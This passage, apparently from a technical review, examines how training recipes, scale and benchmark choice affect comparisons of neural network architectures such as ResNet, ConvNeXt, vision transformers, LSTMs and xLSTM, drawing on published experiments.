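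Ritzert counts hybrids of message passing and attention as transformers. A stricter definition would lower the transformers' share. He also asks whether a GCN with residual connections or positional encodings should still be listed as a GCN, and mostly uses the name given in each paper. A tuned GCN can therefore raise the score recorded for "GCN" even when much of the gain comes from an added component.

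### From ResNet to ConvNeXt

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), an image classification paper, is the clearest record of an old model turning into a new one. Liu, Mao and colleagues started with ResNet-50 and changed it step by step toward the design of Swin-T, a transformer that uses attention within small windows of the image, but they never added attention. They kept the training recipe fixed after the first step and averaged each score over three seeds.

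| Change | ImageNet accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50 with the old recipe) | 76.1% |
| Modern training recipe, 300 epochs | 78.8% |
| More of the blocks in the third of four stages | 79.4% |
| First layer that cuts the image into 4 × 4 patches | 79.5% |
| A separate filter for each channel, and a wider network | 80.5% |
| Blocks that are widest in the middle | 80.6% |
| Filtering step moved to the start of each block | 79.9% |
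| 7 × 7 filters instead of 3 × 3 | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions (such as σ), of a smoother kind | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalization layers | 81.4% |
| A different kind of normalization | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for shrinking the image | 82.0% |

Training contributed 2.7 points and the design changes 3.2. The result, ConvNeXt, beat Swin-T's 81.3% with about the same amount of arithmetic.

The split between gains from training and gains from design depends on the training recipe, and Liu and colleagues based theirs on recipes for transformers. Wightman and colleagues reached 79.8% with a 300-epoch recipe tuned for ResNet-50, which would leave 2.2 points for the design. Some of the design gain also comes from extra computation, because the change to the stages raised the network's computation to match Swin-T's.

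Several changes worked only in combination. Earlier researchers had found that switching the original ResNet from batch to layer normalization made it worse, but the switch helped slightly after the other changes. Using separate layers to shrink the image made training fail until Liu and colleagues added more normalization. Testing any one of these changes alone on the original ResNet could have missed its value.

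ConvNeXt clearly fails the same-computation standard. It also fails the period standard, because its smoother activation function and its normalization came after 2015. But its core operation is convolution, so it can still show what convolution achieves without attention. Liu and colleagues say that every design choice came from vision transformers and that researchers had already studied each one separately in convolutional networks. They gave the network a new name rather than presenting it as a better-trained ResNet.

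"A ConvNet for the 2020s" also tested convolution against attention more directly, by arranging ConvNeXt's blocks in the layout of a plain vision transformer at three sizes. The convolutional networks scored 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6% on ImageNet, and transformers of the same sizes scored 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6%. The transformers' scores came from earlier papers with their own training recipes, so small differences mean little. The near-tie suggests that attention itself gave little or no advantage there at these sizes.

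## Whether one training recipe can be fair to two architectures

Training both kinds of network with the same recipe would help check the near-tie in "A ConvNet for the 2020s", but the result could depend on which recipe is chosen, because one that suits the first network may make the second perform worse.

### Two networks and two recipes

Wightman and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with about as many weights, with each of two recipes. They had put considerable effort into tuning one recipe for each network, A2 for ResNet-50 and T2 for DeiT-S, both with 300 epochs and the same batch size. T2 raised DeiT-S's ImageNet accuracy to 80.4%, from 79.8% in its original paper, so neither network was a poorly tuned baseline.

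| | A2 (tuned for ResNet-50) | T2 (tuned for DeiT-S) | Change from A2 to T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% | −0.7 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% | +0.8 |
| DeiT-S's lead | −0.3 | +1.2 | +1.5 |

ResNet-50 beats DeiT-S by 0.3 points when both are trained with A2, but DeiT-S leads by 1.2 points when both are trained with T2. If each network gets its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points, 80.4 to 79.9.

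The 1.5 in the corner of the table is the interaction, the amount by which the architecture's effect depends on the recipe. Writing R for ResNet-50 and D for DeiT-S,

interaction = [*f*(D, T2) − *f*(R, T2)] − [*f*(D, A2) − *f*(R, A2)] = 1.2 − (−0.3) = 1.5

Here the interaction is three times as large as one network's lead over the other when both are at their best. If the interaction were zero, both recipes would give the same lead, and either would do for the comparison.

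Chance can't explain an interaction of this size. If DeiT-S varies between runs as much as ResNet-50 does, the interaction, which combines four runs, has a standard deviation of about 0.2. ResNet-50's win under A2 is much less certain. Replacing ResNet-50's score with its average over 100 runs would cut the lead to about 0.1.

### Why the gain has no unique split

Going from ResNet-50 with A2 to DeiT-S with T2 gains 0.5 points, and there are two ways to divide them.

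- Change the architecture first, and the score goes from 79.9 to 79.6 to 80.4. The architecture contributes −0.3 points and the recipe +0.8.
- Change the recipe first, and the score goes from 79.9 to 79.2 to 80.4. The recipe contributes −0.7 points and the architecture +1.2.

The architecture's share of the gain is therefore either −60% or 240%, depending on whether the architecture or the training is changed first. Both figures are correct. They differ by the interaction between architecture and training, which can't be credited to either alone. The estimate by Bello and colleagues that training supplied about three-quarters of ResNet-200's improvement calls for the same caution, because they changed the training first and the design second.

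Averaging the two orders attributes 0.45 points to the architecture and 0.05 to the recipe, but this split holds only for these two recipes. The same paper reports scores for both networks under A1 and A3, which were also tuned for ResNet-50.

| Recipe | Epochs | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | DeiT-S's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 (smaller images) | 100 | 78.1% | 73.8% | −4.3 |
| A2 | 300 | 79.9% | 79.6% | −0.3 |
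| A1 | 600 | 80.4% | 80.6% | +0.2 |
| T2 | 300 | 79.2% | 80.4% | +1.2 |

The transformer trails ResNet-50 by an average of 0.8 points across all four recipes. Someone who wanted ResNet-50 to win could choose the A3 recipe and still truthfully say that both networks were trained the same way.

The test set matters as well. On ImageNet-V2, DeiT-S leads under both recipes.

| | A2 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
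| ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| DeiT-S | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| DeiT-S's lead | +0.2 | +1.3 |

The 0.2-point lead is well within the variation between runs, but the 1.3-point lead is not. ResNet-50 also gains nothing from its own recipe on ImageNet-V2, although A2 beat T2 by 0.7 points on the usual photographs. Wightman and colleagues tuned both recipes on those photographs, so part of A2's advantage may be a chance fit to them. Results on ImageNet-V2 vary too much between runs to confirm this.

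### Other networks under the ResNet recipes

Wightman and colleagues' results with other networks show the same bias. ViT-B and EfficientNet-B4 fell short of their original scores under A1, A2 and A3.

| Network | Original score | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% | 79.8% | 78.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 82.0% | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.9% | 81.6% | 82.4% | 81.2% |
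| ViT-B (transformer) | 81.8% | 80.4% | 79.8% | 76.0% |

ViT-B leads ResNet-152 by 3.5 points in the original scores but trails it by 1.6 under A1. The original comparison favors the transformer because ResNet-152's score comes from an old recipe, while the A1 comparison favors the ResNet. When Wightman and colleagues strengthened the regularization for ResNet-152, it reached 82.4%, 0.6 points above ViT-B's original score. This third comparison is probably the most accurate, although they did not give ViT-B a new recipe of its own.

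EfficientNet-B4 does about as much arithmetic per photograph as ResNet-50. It beat ResNet-50 by 6.8 points in the original scores and by 1.2 when both were trained with the shared A1 recipe. Its lead is 2.5 points if we compare each network's best score in the table, so the original comparison overstated its advantage and the shared recipe understated it.

Even two versions of one network can respond differently to a change of training recipe. In *FBNetV3*, Dai, Wan and colleagues (2020) enlarged ResNet-18 in two ways, making one copy 1.4 times as wide and the other twice as deep. With one recipe, the wide copy scored 70.8% and the deep copy 70.7%. With another, the scores were 73.3% and 73.8%. The wide copy's 0.1-point lead under the first recipe means nothing by itself, but switching to the second raised the deep copy's score by 3.1 points and the wide copy's by 2.5.

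### The case for a fixed recipe

Many researchers still prefer a shared recipe. If two runs differ only in architecture, the difference in their scores is the effect of the architecture, at least under that recipe. Nobody can favor one architecture by tuning it more than the other. The experiment also requires little enough compute to cover dozens of designs, and researchers can learn whether a change will help in the training setup they already have.

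*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) used this approach and found that many published changes to the transformer did not improve it. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications. They trained language models with 1.2 billion weights on the same 23 billion tokens, with one learning rate and no tuning for individual modifications. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that two modifications beat the unmodified transformer, five were worse and twelve were indistinguishable from it. The best modification, Softpick, which replaces the usual attention weights, averaged 49.2% on 12 language benchmarks, against 48.3% for the baseline.

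The study also shows the weakness of the approach. HybridNorm, the other successful modification, moves some of the normalization layers. At 3 billion weights, its training failed with all three seeds, and two other modifications also failed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned recipe might have stabilized any of the three. They used settings typical for the unmodified transformer, which suited the baseline but were not tuned for the modifications. The results are good evidence that most of these changes don't help when added without retuning, but weaker evidence that they can't help at all.

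Google's tuning guide recommends fixing a setting when tuning it would be a greater burden than the limit that fixing it puts on the conclusion. The more a setting interacts with what is being tested, the more damage fixing it does. By that rule, fixing the whole recipe is reasonable when testing a small change to one layer, but hard to defend when comparing a convolutional network with a transformer.

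### The case for separate recipes

To compare what two architectures can achieve, each should be trained with its own best recipe. A shared recipe, or even a shared list of candidate settings, can make an architecture look incapable when it is only poorly trained.

*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) gives a clear example from associative recall, a task in which a model reads a series of key-value pairs, such as C 7 and P 1, and must then give the value for one of the keys. Earlier researchers had reported that recurrent models, including state-space models, could do this only if their running summary was about as large as the text was long. Those researchers had trained transformers and recurrent models with the same short list of learning rates.

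In a study of over 3,000 runs, Okpekpe and Orvieto tested learning rates spaced much more closely than those in the earlier list. Two-layer transformers solved the task over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena, another alternative to attention, scored near zero at most learning rates and nearly perfectly within a narrow range that the earlier list could miss. With a suitable learning rate, Mamba solved the task on texts much longer than the size of its summary. The wide spacing of the earlier list therefore explained part of the gap between the architectures, but not all of it, since Hyena still did worse than transformers when both were small.

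The same thing happens with single components. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested the effect of adding a short convolution to recurrent networks with only about 29,000 weights. In one kind of network, when both versions used the same learning rate, the convolution raised recall accuracy from 0.52 to 0.98. When they tuned the learning rate for each version, the scores were 0.87 and 1.00, so the gain shrank from 0.47 to 0.13. The gain may be smaller still, because the version without the convolution did best at the highest of the three learning rates tried. Google's guide treats a best value at the edge of the range as a sign that the range is too narrow.

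Tuning doesn't always shrink a gap, though. In a network modeled on Mamba-2, the version without the convolution scored no higher than 0.17 at any of the three learning rates, while the version with it scored 0.59 without retuning. Boesch and Wee conclude that researchers should always state how they tuned when they report the size of an effect.

If each architecture gets its own recipe, nobody can be sure that either recipe is the best one. Two groups can each tune for a week and still do unequal jobs, especially if one architecture has ten years of published advice. Tuning more settings doesn't necessarily help. Google's guide warns that the more settings researchers tune on a limited budget, the greater the risk that they tune them too little for some architecture and draw the wrong conclusion. The best recipe also depends on how much computation a run may use, so "each at its best" has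 no definite meaning until someone sets a limit.

### The case for judging the pair

A third group doesn't try to divide the credit between architecture and recipe, because people who use a model get both together and the division is pointless if the two interact strongly. Wightman and colleagues lean this way in their conclusion, writing that "the architecture and training should be optimized jointly."

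Dai and colleagues built a search on this principle. It looks for the architecture *A* and recipe *h* that solve

max acc(*A*, *h*), subject to *g*ᵢ(*A*) ≤ *C*ᵢ

where acc is accuracy and each *g*ᵢ is a cost, such as the amount of arithmetic, with a limit *C*ᵢ. The search covers about 10¹⁷ architectures and 10⁷ recipes. Training them all is impossible, so a small network learns to predict the accuracy of a pair from a limited number of real runs. An ordinary architecture search, which fixes the recipe in advance, would discard any design that does well only with a different one.

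But a verdict on pairs of architecture and recipe is little help to someone who wants to know which idea to reuse. *FBNetV3* also offers some evidence that recipes transfer more easily between networks than this position implies. Dai and colleagues tuned a recipe for one small network and applied it unchanged to others, which raised their accuracy by up to 5.7 points. ResNet-50 ended up 0.9 points above ResNet-152's old score. Part of a recipe's benefit therefore carries over to almost any network. Crediting that part to the new pair repeats the mistake of comparing a new model with an old baseline score.

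### A 2026 search that tried to separate the two

The experiments in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) bear on all three positions. In the AgentNAS system, a language model proposes network designs together with training recipes, receives their scores and proposes more. An evolutionary search then swaps modules in the best design. AgentNAS beat every published result in the comparison on 11 of 17 tasks, but both its architectures and its training recipes were new.

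To separate the two, they first took the earliest design that the language model proposed for each of six tasks. The model could tune only the recipe in one experiment and could change both the design and the recipe in the other, with 160 trials in each. The table gives test errors, in percent except for Darcy Flow. The last column is the gain from tuning only the recipe divided by the gain from searching both.

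| Task | First design | Recipe tuned | Design and recipe searched | Recipe's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical (images projected onto a sphere) | 77.32 | 68.41 | 45.08 | 28% |
| NinaPro (hand gestures from muscle signals) | 13.81 | 10.32 | 8.35 | 64% |
| Darcy Flow (fluid in porous material) | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 18% |
| CIFARTile (grids of four photographs) | 69.64 | 57.23 | 11.20 | 21% |
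| Chesseract (outcomes of chess games) | 44.57 | 40.93 | 33.84 | 34% |
| Language | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.85 | No gain |

Jeong and colleagues conclude that architecture search improves the design far more than recipe tuning on five of the six tasks. That is right for four of them, but on NinaPro, recipe tuning alone achieved nearly two-thirds of the gain. On Language, searching both the architecture and the recipe lowered the validation error but raised the test error, and errors this small vary a lot between runs.

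The starting point also makes the architecture look better than it is on CIFARTile. The task has four classes, so random guessing gives an error of 75%. The first design was barely better than that, and no training recipe could have made it perform well.

In their other experiment, they compared AgentNAS with a stronger rival, the earlier search system einspace, by retraining the final AgentNAS architectures with einspace's fixed recipe. This gives scores for three of the four combinations of architecture and recipe. Those are enough to split AgentNAS's lead between the two in one order, changing the architecture first and then the recipe.

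| Task | einspace | AgentNAS, einspace's recipe | AgentNAS, own recipe | Lead from architecture | Lead from recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 66.37 | 58.83 | 38.71 | 7.54 | 20.12 |
| CIFARTile | 37.24 | 17.99 | 8.48 | 19.25 | 9.51 |
| Chesseract | 38.14 | 30.79 | 31.39 | 7.35 | −0.60 |
| Language | 2.08 | 1.81 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 1.32 |
| Darcy Flow | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.006 | −0.003 | 0.011 |
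| NinaPro | 6.37 | 8.50 | 8.04 | −2.13 | 0.46 |

AgentNAS wins four of the six tasks with einspace's recipe and five with its own, so the result on Darcy Flow depends on which comparison one considers fair. The architecture accounts for more of the lead than the recipe does only on CIFARTile and Chesseract. These two tasks are the strongest evidence of a real architectural gain, because the architecture also did better in the first experiment.

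On Spherical, the share credited to the recipe varies widely, from 28% of the gain in the first experiment to 73% of the lead in the second. The experiments have different starting points, so the figures need not agree. Both recipes run for 200 epochs, but einspace's learning rate is 25 times as high as the one AgentNAS ended up with, and its weight decay is a hundredth as large. Retraining the AgentNAS design with einspace's recipe therefore probably understates its performance, just as A1 understated ViT-B's. The 38.71% error reported with AgentNAS's own recipe came from a lucky run, and the average over ten seeds was 45.21%.

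There is no score for einspace's architectures trained with AgentNAS's recipes, so it is unknown how much einspace would have gained from them. Comparing each method under its own recipe doesn't show both at their best either, because AgentNAS searched for a recipe on every task while einspace used a fixed one. On Darcy Flow, AgentNAS trained for 1,000 epochs and einspace for 200, which Jeong and colleagues think explains part of the difference in results.

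### Ease of tuning as a merit

One defense of the shared recipe is that a good architecture shouldn't need its own. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Backbone-Optimizer Coupling Bias in Visual Representation Learning*, argue that a well-designed network should score well with many optimizers, which makes it easier to use for people who can't do much tuning. They trained ResNet-50 with the A2 recipe and DeiT-S with its own, swapping in 20 optimizers. The table shows a selection of the ImageNet results.

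| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Adan (best for both) | 79.91% | 80.81% |
| AdamW | 79.88% | 80.38% |
| LARS | 79.66% | 73.18% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 78.82% | 75.35% |
| AdaGrad (worst for both) | 74.92% | 54.96% |

ResNet-50 scored higher with 14 of the 20 optimizers, but DeiT-S scored higher with each of its own three best optimizers. ResNet-50 is therefore the better choice for someone who picks an optimizer at random, and DeiT-S for someone who can try several. Li and colleagues accept this trade-off and suggest that a network closely tied to one kind of optimizer may reach a higher best score.

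Ease of tuning is a real advantage, but it is separate from a high best score, and a single number can't show both. Dodge and colleagues proposed a curve that does, plotting the expected best score against the number of trials. Ease of tuning matters most for models so large that researchers have the budget for only one run.

It is also hard to know whether a network is easy to train because of its architecture. Common default settings come from years of work on common designs, so a familiar network will seem easy to train partly because people have already found its settings. Small design changes can also make training easier. Li and colleagues report that an extra normalization step made the second version of ConvNeXt less dependent on its optimizer than the first.

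Evidence conflicts on how sensitive state-space models are to the learning rate. Okpekpe and Orvieto regard the narrow range of learning rates that works for these models as a basic difference from transformers. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) tested a variant of the same recall task and found pure state-space models surprisingly tolerant of the learning rate. The sensitive networks were some of those that mixed many state-space layers with a few transformer layers. The ranking of the designs stayed mostly the same between learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.001, so in that experiment a single well-chosen learning rate would have given nearly the same order as separate tuning.

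## Whether the results hold with more data and computation

Researchers usually retrain an older network at one size and on one data set. A network that matches a newer one in such a test can still fall behind when both get a thousand times more computation, because the newer design's advantage may grow with scale. This possibility is the strongest argument that architectural progress is real.

### Compute-equivalent gain and the scaling exponent

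A language model's loss falls smoothly as the training computation *C* grows, and a simple curve often fits it well:

*L* = *E* + *aC*^(−α)

*E* is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The scaling exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. Ten times more computation multiplies that part by 10^(−α), which reduces it by 15% if α is 0.07 and by 19% if α is 0.09.

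The compute-equivalent gain *f*(*C*) is the factor by which a new method reduces the computation needed to match an old one. The new method reaches the same loss with *C*/*f*(*C*) as the old method reaches with *C*. If the loss above *E* is *aC*^(−α) for the old method and *bC*^(−β) for the new one, then

*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)^(1/β) × *C*^(1 − α/β)

When the exponents are equal, *C* cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. The gain grows with scale if the new method has the larger exponent.

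Suppose the old method's loss above *E* is 3.00 *C*^(−0.07) and the new method's is 2.95 *C*^(−0.09), with *C* measured in multiples of the smallest run.

| Computation | Old method | New method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.95 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.17 | 1.95 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 9.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.14 | 0.85 | 26 |

Someone who could do only the smallest run might attribute the 0.05 gap to chance. The gain would have stayed at 1.2 if both exponents had been 0.09. A gain can also shrink with scale, as Wen and colleagues found for matrix-based optimizers.

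### LSTMs against transformers

The LSTM that Melis and colleagues retuned in 2017 beat newer recurrent networks, but they did not compare it with transformers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026). They trained both on the same web text, using LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. Their LSTM recipe largely followed the 2017 one. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and derived a rule for setting the learning rate.

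The researchers changed the 2017 setup where it hurt the LSTM. Dropout helps on small datasets, but web text is so plentiful that the network hardly overfits. A small LSTM had a loss of 6.5 with the old dropout settings and 5.9 without dropout. They used one layer because two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size.

The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. By the formula above, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's computation grows tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate an advantage of about 77 times at the amounts of computation developers used in 2017.

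That last figure is an extrapolation, and the 29 probably is too. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, the largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ operations, but the fitted curve reaches the lower threshold only near 10¹⁸. The researchers also extended the curves to 2023, assuming a typical training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations that year, and estimated that all the improvements they counted made training 3,360 times as efficient as with an LSTM. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than they measured, that estimate could range from 485 to 35,860.

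Tuning is another source of doubt. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs, and they say better hyperparameters might narrow the gap. Most of the LSTM's settings came from work on much smaller data sets. The training procedure also stopped the LSTM's error signal after 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from connections across all 128 tokens of a passage. If such settings hurt large LSTMs more than small ones, the LSTM's estimated exponent is too low. But the largest gain from retuning in the optimizer studies was about twofold, so tuning alone seems unlikely to remove a gap of 8 to 29 times. The transformer's advantage is well supported, but how fast it grows is much less certain.

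### Changes to the transformer since 2017

Newer components have improved the transformer far less. Gundlach and colleagues tested several changes one at a time on a transformer with 3.6 million weights.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the original kind | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
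| Newer learning-rate schedule | Less than 1.05 |

They then built a 2017-style transformer without any of these improvements and trained it at many sizes. Its exponent was 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version, a difference they treat as negligible. By the formula above, however, the modern version's advantage grows by about 10% for every tenfold increase in computation, so it would grow by a factor of 1.8 over a millionfold increase.

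Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer is 3.55 times as efficient as the old one, but the fitted curves give only 1.33 times. With the step from the LSTM included, the predicted gain is 21.7 times and the measured gain is 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may do worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. An ablation that puts one old component into a modern network can exaggerate that component's importance in the same way. The size of the exaggeration depends on how the gain is measured. Individual training curves, without a fit across sizes, give a combined gain of 2.7 times, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

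A gain that grows with scale can come from how computation is divided between model size and training text, rather than from architecture. Under an influential rule from 2020, most extra computation went into larger models, while the "Chinchilla" rule from 2022 increases model size and training text at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to the Chinchilla rule made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 budgets, and that the gain would be greater at larger budgets.

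The choice of baseline also affects how fast the field seems to improve. Mixture-of-experts transformers use only part of the network for each token. A series of ever larger ones seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but stays about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Past rates of algorithmic progress are therefore a somewhat doubtful guide to future ones, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

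### A recurrent network that keeps up

Recurrent networks can scale well, despite the LSTM's low exponent. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned recurrent network that can process a whole text in parallel during training. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion weights on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For every amount of training computation they tested, xLSTM reached a lower loss than a transformer built like Meta's Llama 2.

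Part of the reason is that the computation needed to combine information across a text grows with the square of the text's length for attention, but only in proportion to the length for xLSTM. In passages of 8,192 tokens, this difference leaves room for a larger network within the same computing budget. When each architecture had the best size for its budget, models with the same number of weights had nearly the same loss.

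Beck and colleagues develop xLSTM, and they trained both architectures with a recipe adapted from an earlier xLSTM model. A recipe made for transformers might reduce xLSTM's lead. They measured only the loss, not performance on other tasks. Even so, their runs are far larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues. Together the two studies support the case for architectural progress, because they suggest that the old LSTM scales poorly and that a better recurrent design can fix this.

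### Convolutional networks and transformers for images

In image classification, researchers disagree about whether transformers scale better than convolutional networks. The claim that they do goes back to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer, or ViT. By 2022, Liu and colleagues were calling it a widely held belief.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ViTs and modified ResNets on subsets of JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million labeled images. With 9 million images, a small ViT did much worse than ResNet-50, which takes slightly more computation. With 90 million or more, the ViT did better. They attribute this to useful assumptions built into convolutional networks, such as that neighboring pixels belong together, which a transformer has to learn from data. They didn't adjust the regularization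 for the smaller subsets, and the ViT might have needed less data to catch up if they had.

When trained on the full collection, ViTs matched the average score of ResNets on five data sets with one-quarter to one-half of the computation. The ResNets used the same optimizer as the ViTs, but their design dated from 2015.

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues objected that many ViT papers compared their models with weak convolutional baselines, usually the original ResNet. They took NFNet, a convolutional family from 2021, without changing its design, pretrained it on 4 billion images, fine-tuned it on ImageNet and compared it with published ViT scores.

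| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Pretraining (TPU-v4 core-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

With an extra augmentation technique during fine-tuning, the NFNet reached 90.4%. Smith and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that pretrained ViTs beat pretrained convolutional networks in a fair comparison. The results support this claim better than the stronger one in the paper's title. The researchers did not retrain the ViTs, which had learned from a 3-billion-image version of the collection. They estimated the ViTs' training hours from training speeds on a chip for which NFNet's designers had optimized NFNet.

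Accuracy near 90% is also an insensitive measure of efficiency. ViT-G/14 used 2.3 times as much computation as ViT-g/14 and scored 0.25 points more. Two models that tie to within 0.2 points could therefore differ nearly twofold in efficiency, the lower end of the range Dosovitskiy and colleagues had claimed.

In more recent work on medical imaging, a transformer benefited more from being enlarged than a convolutional network did. Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, pretrained both kinds of network on 2.1 million three-dimensional scans. Enlarging the transformer from 205 to 674 million weights clearly improved its results on their development tasks. Enlarging the convolutional network from 102 to 696 million weights helped only on the two detection tasks.

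The smaller convolutional network still did best on segmentation. It beat the much larger transformer across 34 data sets, and it beat nnU-Net trained from scratch by 1.9 Dice points. The transformer had the best average rank in classification, though its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error. One of those models, CT-FM, is convolutional and had an average score of 0.749, compared with the transformer's 0.748. Its developers pretrained it to tell scans apart. Harsy and colleagues pretrained theirs to fill in hidden parts of a scan, and they suspect that this method doesn't prepare convolutional networks well for classification. The pretraining method might also explain why their convolutional network scaled poorly, since Smith and colleagues found that NFNets kept improving with size when trained on labeled images.

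### What a tie can mean

Two networks can tie on a benchmark for several reasons, and each predicts a different result in a further experiment.

| Reason for the tie | Further experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark is saturated | Test the same networks with cleaner labels, harder examples or a finer score | A difference appears |
| There is too little training data | Train both on much more data | One network pulls ahead |
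| The two curves happen to cross | Train both with smaller and larger budgets | The order reverses |
| The networks are equally good | Do all of these | The networks stay together |

A benchmark is saturated when the best models have almost no room left to improve. This can happen well below 100% accuracy if some of the labels are wrong or ambiguous. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet photographs have more than one plausible label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) scored models against new labels that allow several answers per image. Some models were already more accurate on this measure than ImageNet's original labels. Among the best models, a higher score on the original labels had also become a less reliable sign of a higher score on the new ones.

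NFNet and the ViTs may therefore tie at about 90% partly because the benchmark is saturated. Comparing their losses on held-out pretraining images would be a more sensitive test. Smith and colleagues report that NFNet's loss on these images falls steadily as computation increases, but they give no matching figures for ViTs.

Saturation is a less likely explanation for close scores around 80%, such as those of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, because larger networks do much better on the same photographs. Limited data is more plausible. ImageNet has 1.3 million training photographs, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found ResNets still ahead with 9 million. Their large ViT did worse than their medium-sized one when they pretrained both on ImageNet, and it showed its full advantage only with 300 million images. A result on ImageNet alone is good evidence for people with about a million images, but it can't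 establish which design is better with a hundred times as many.

When two architectures get similar results, real equality is the hardest explanation to establish, because an experiment can only show that they perform equally well over the range of data and computation it covers. Their performance might diverge just beyond the largest run.

### Rankings on a different data set

A result can be tested on more data of the same kind or on a different kind of data. Models' rankings carry over to new data better than their scores do, so Hardt, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on newly collected photographs. In one of its comparisons, none of the top 13 models moved by more than one place in the ranking.

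Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, made the test much harder. They built a data set of the same size as ImageNet, with a thousand images in each of a thousand categories, but made it as different as they could:

- None of the categories appear in ImageNet.
- The images come from a huge web crawl, and software chose them by comparing their captions with the definitions of the categories.
- Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong.

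Researchers trained nine architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on a data set other than ImageNet, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the architectures ranked in the same order. The relative gains were also nearly the same. The best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both data sets, and the correlation across all nine was 0.99.

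This is good evidence that progress on ImageNet was not just a fit to one set of photographs. It is weaker evidence about architectures, because each network kept most of its original training recipe. ResNet-152's recipe was 90 epochs with a simple learning-rate schedule, while ConvNeXt's was 600 epochs with Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing. ViT-B ranks just above ResNet-152 on both data sets, but Wightman and colleagues raised ResNet-152's ImageNet score above ViT-B's original score by changing only the training.

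The nine networks also span a decade of large improvements, so their order is easier to reproduce than the order of networks with similar performance. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the nine on the much smaller CIFAR-10, most of the best ones performed too similarly to rank reliably.

The ranking of architectures on one data set doesn't always hold on another. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 randomly generated convolutional networks on several data sets. The networks that did well on ImageNet also did well on a set of insect images but tended to do badly on another set, Powerline.

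The order of models on a leaderboard is more trustworthy than their scores, but it ranks trained models rather than architectures. Hardt warns that the stability of rankings in the ImageNet years doesn't extend to multi-task benchmarks for language models. Adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can change which of the strongest models comes first.

### Speed and memory

Two architectures with the same accuracy can differ greatly in the resources they need to run. Compute-equivalent gain doesn't fully capture this difference because it measures arithmetic operations, not time. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention, which speeds up attention without reducing the number of operations. They also found that some newer components made training more reliable but barely improved efficiency.

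Beck and colleagues estimate running time from whichever of two limits is slower:

time ≈ max(operations / *r*, bytes moved / *b*) + overhead

Here *r* is the number of operations the chip completes per second, and *b* is the number of bytes it can move to or from memory per second. The memory limit, *b*, made EfficientNet slower than the retrained ResNets.

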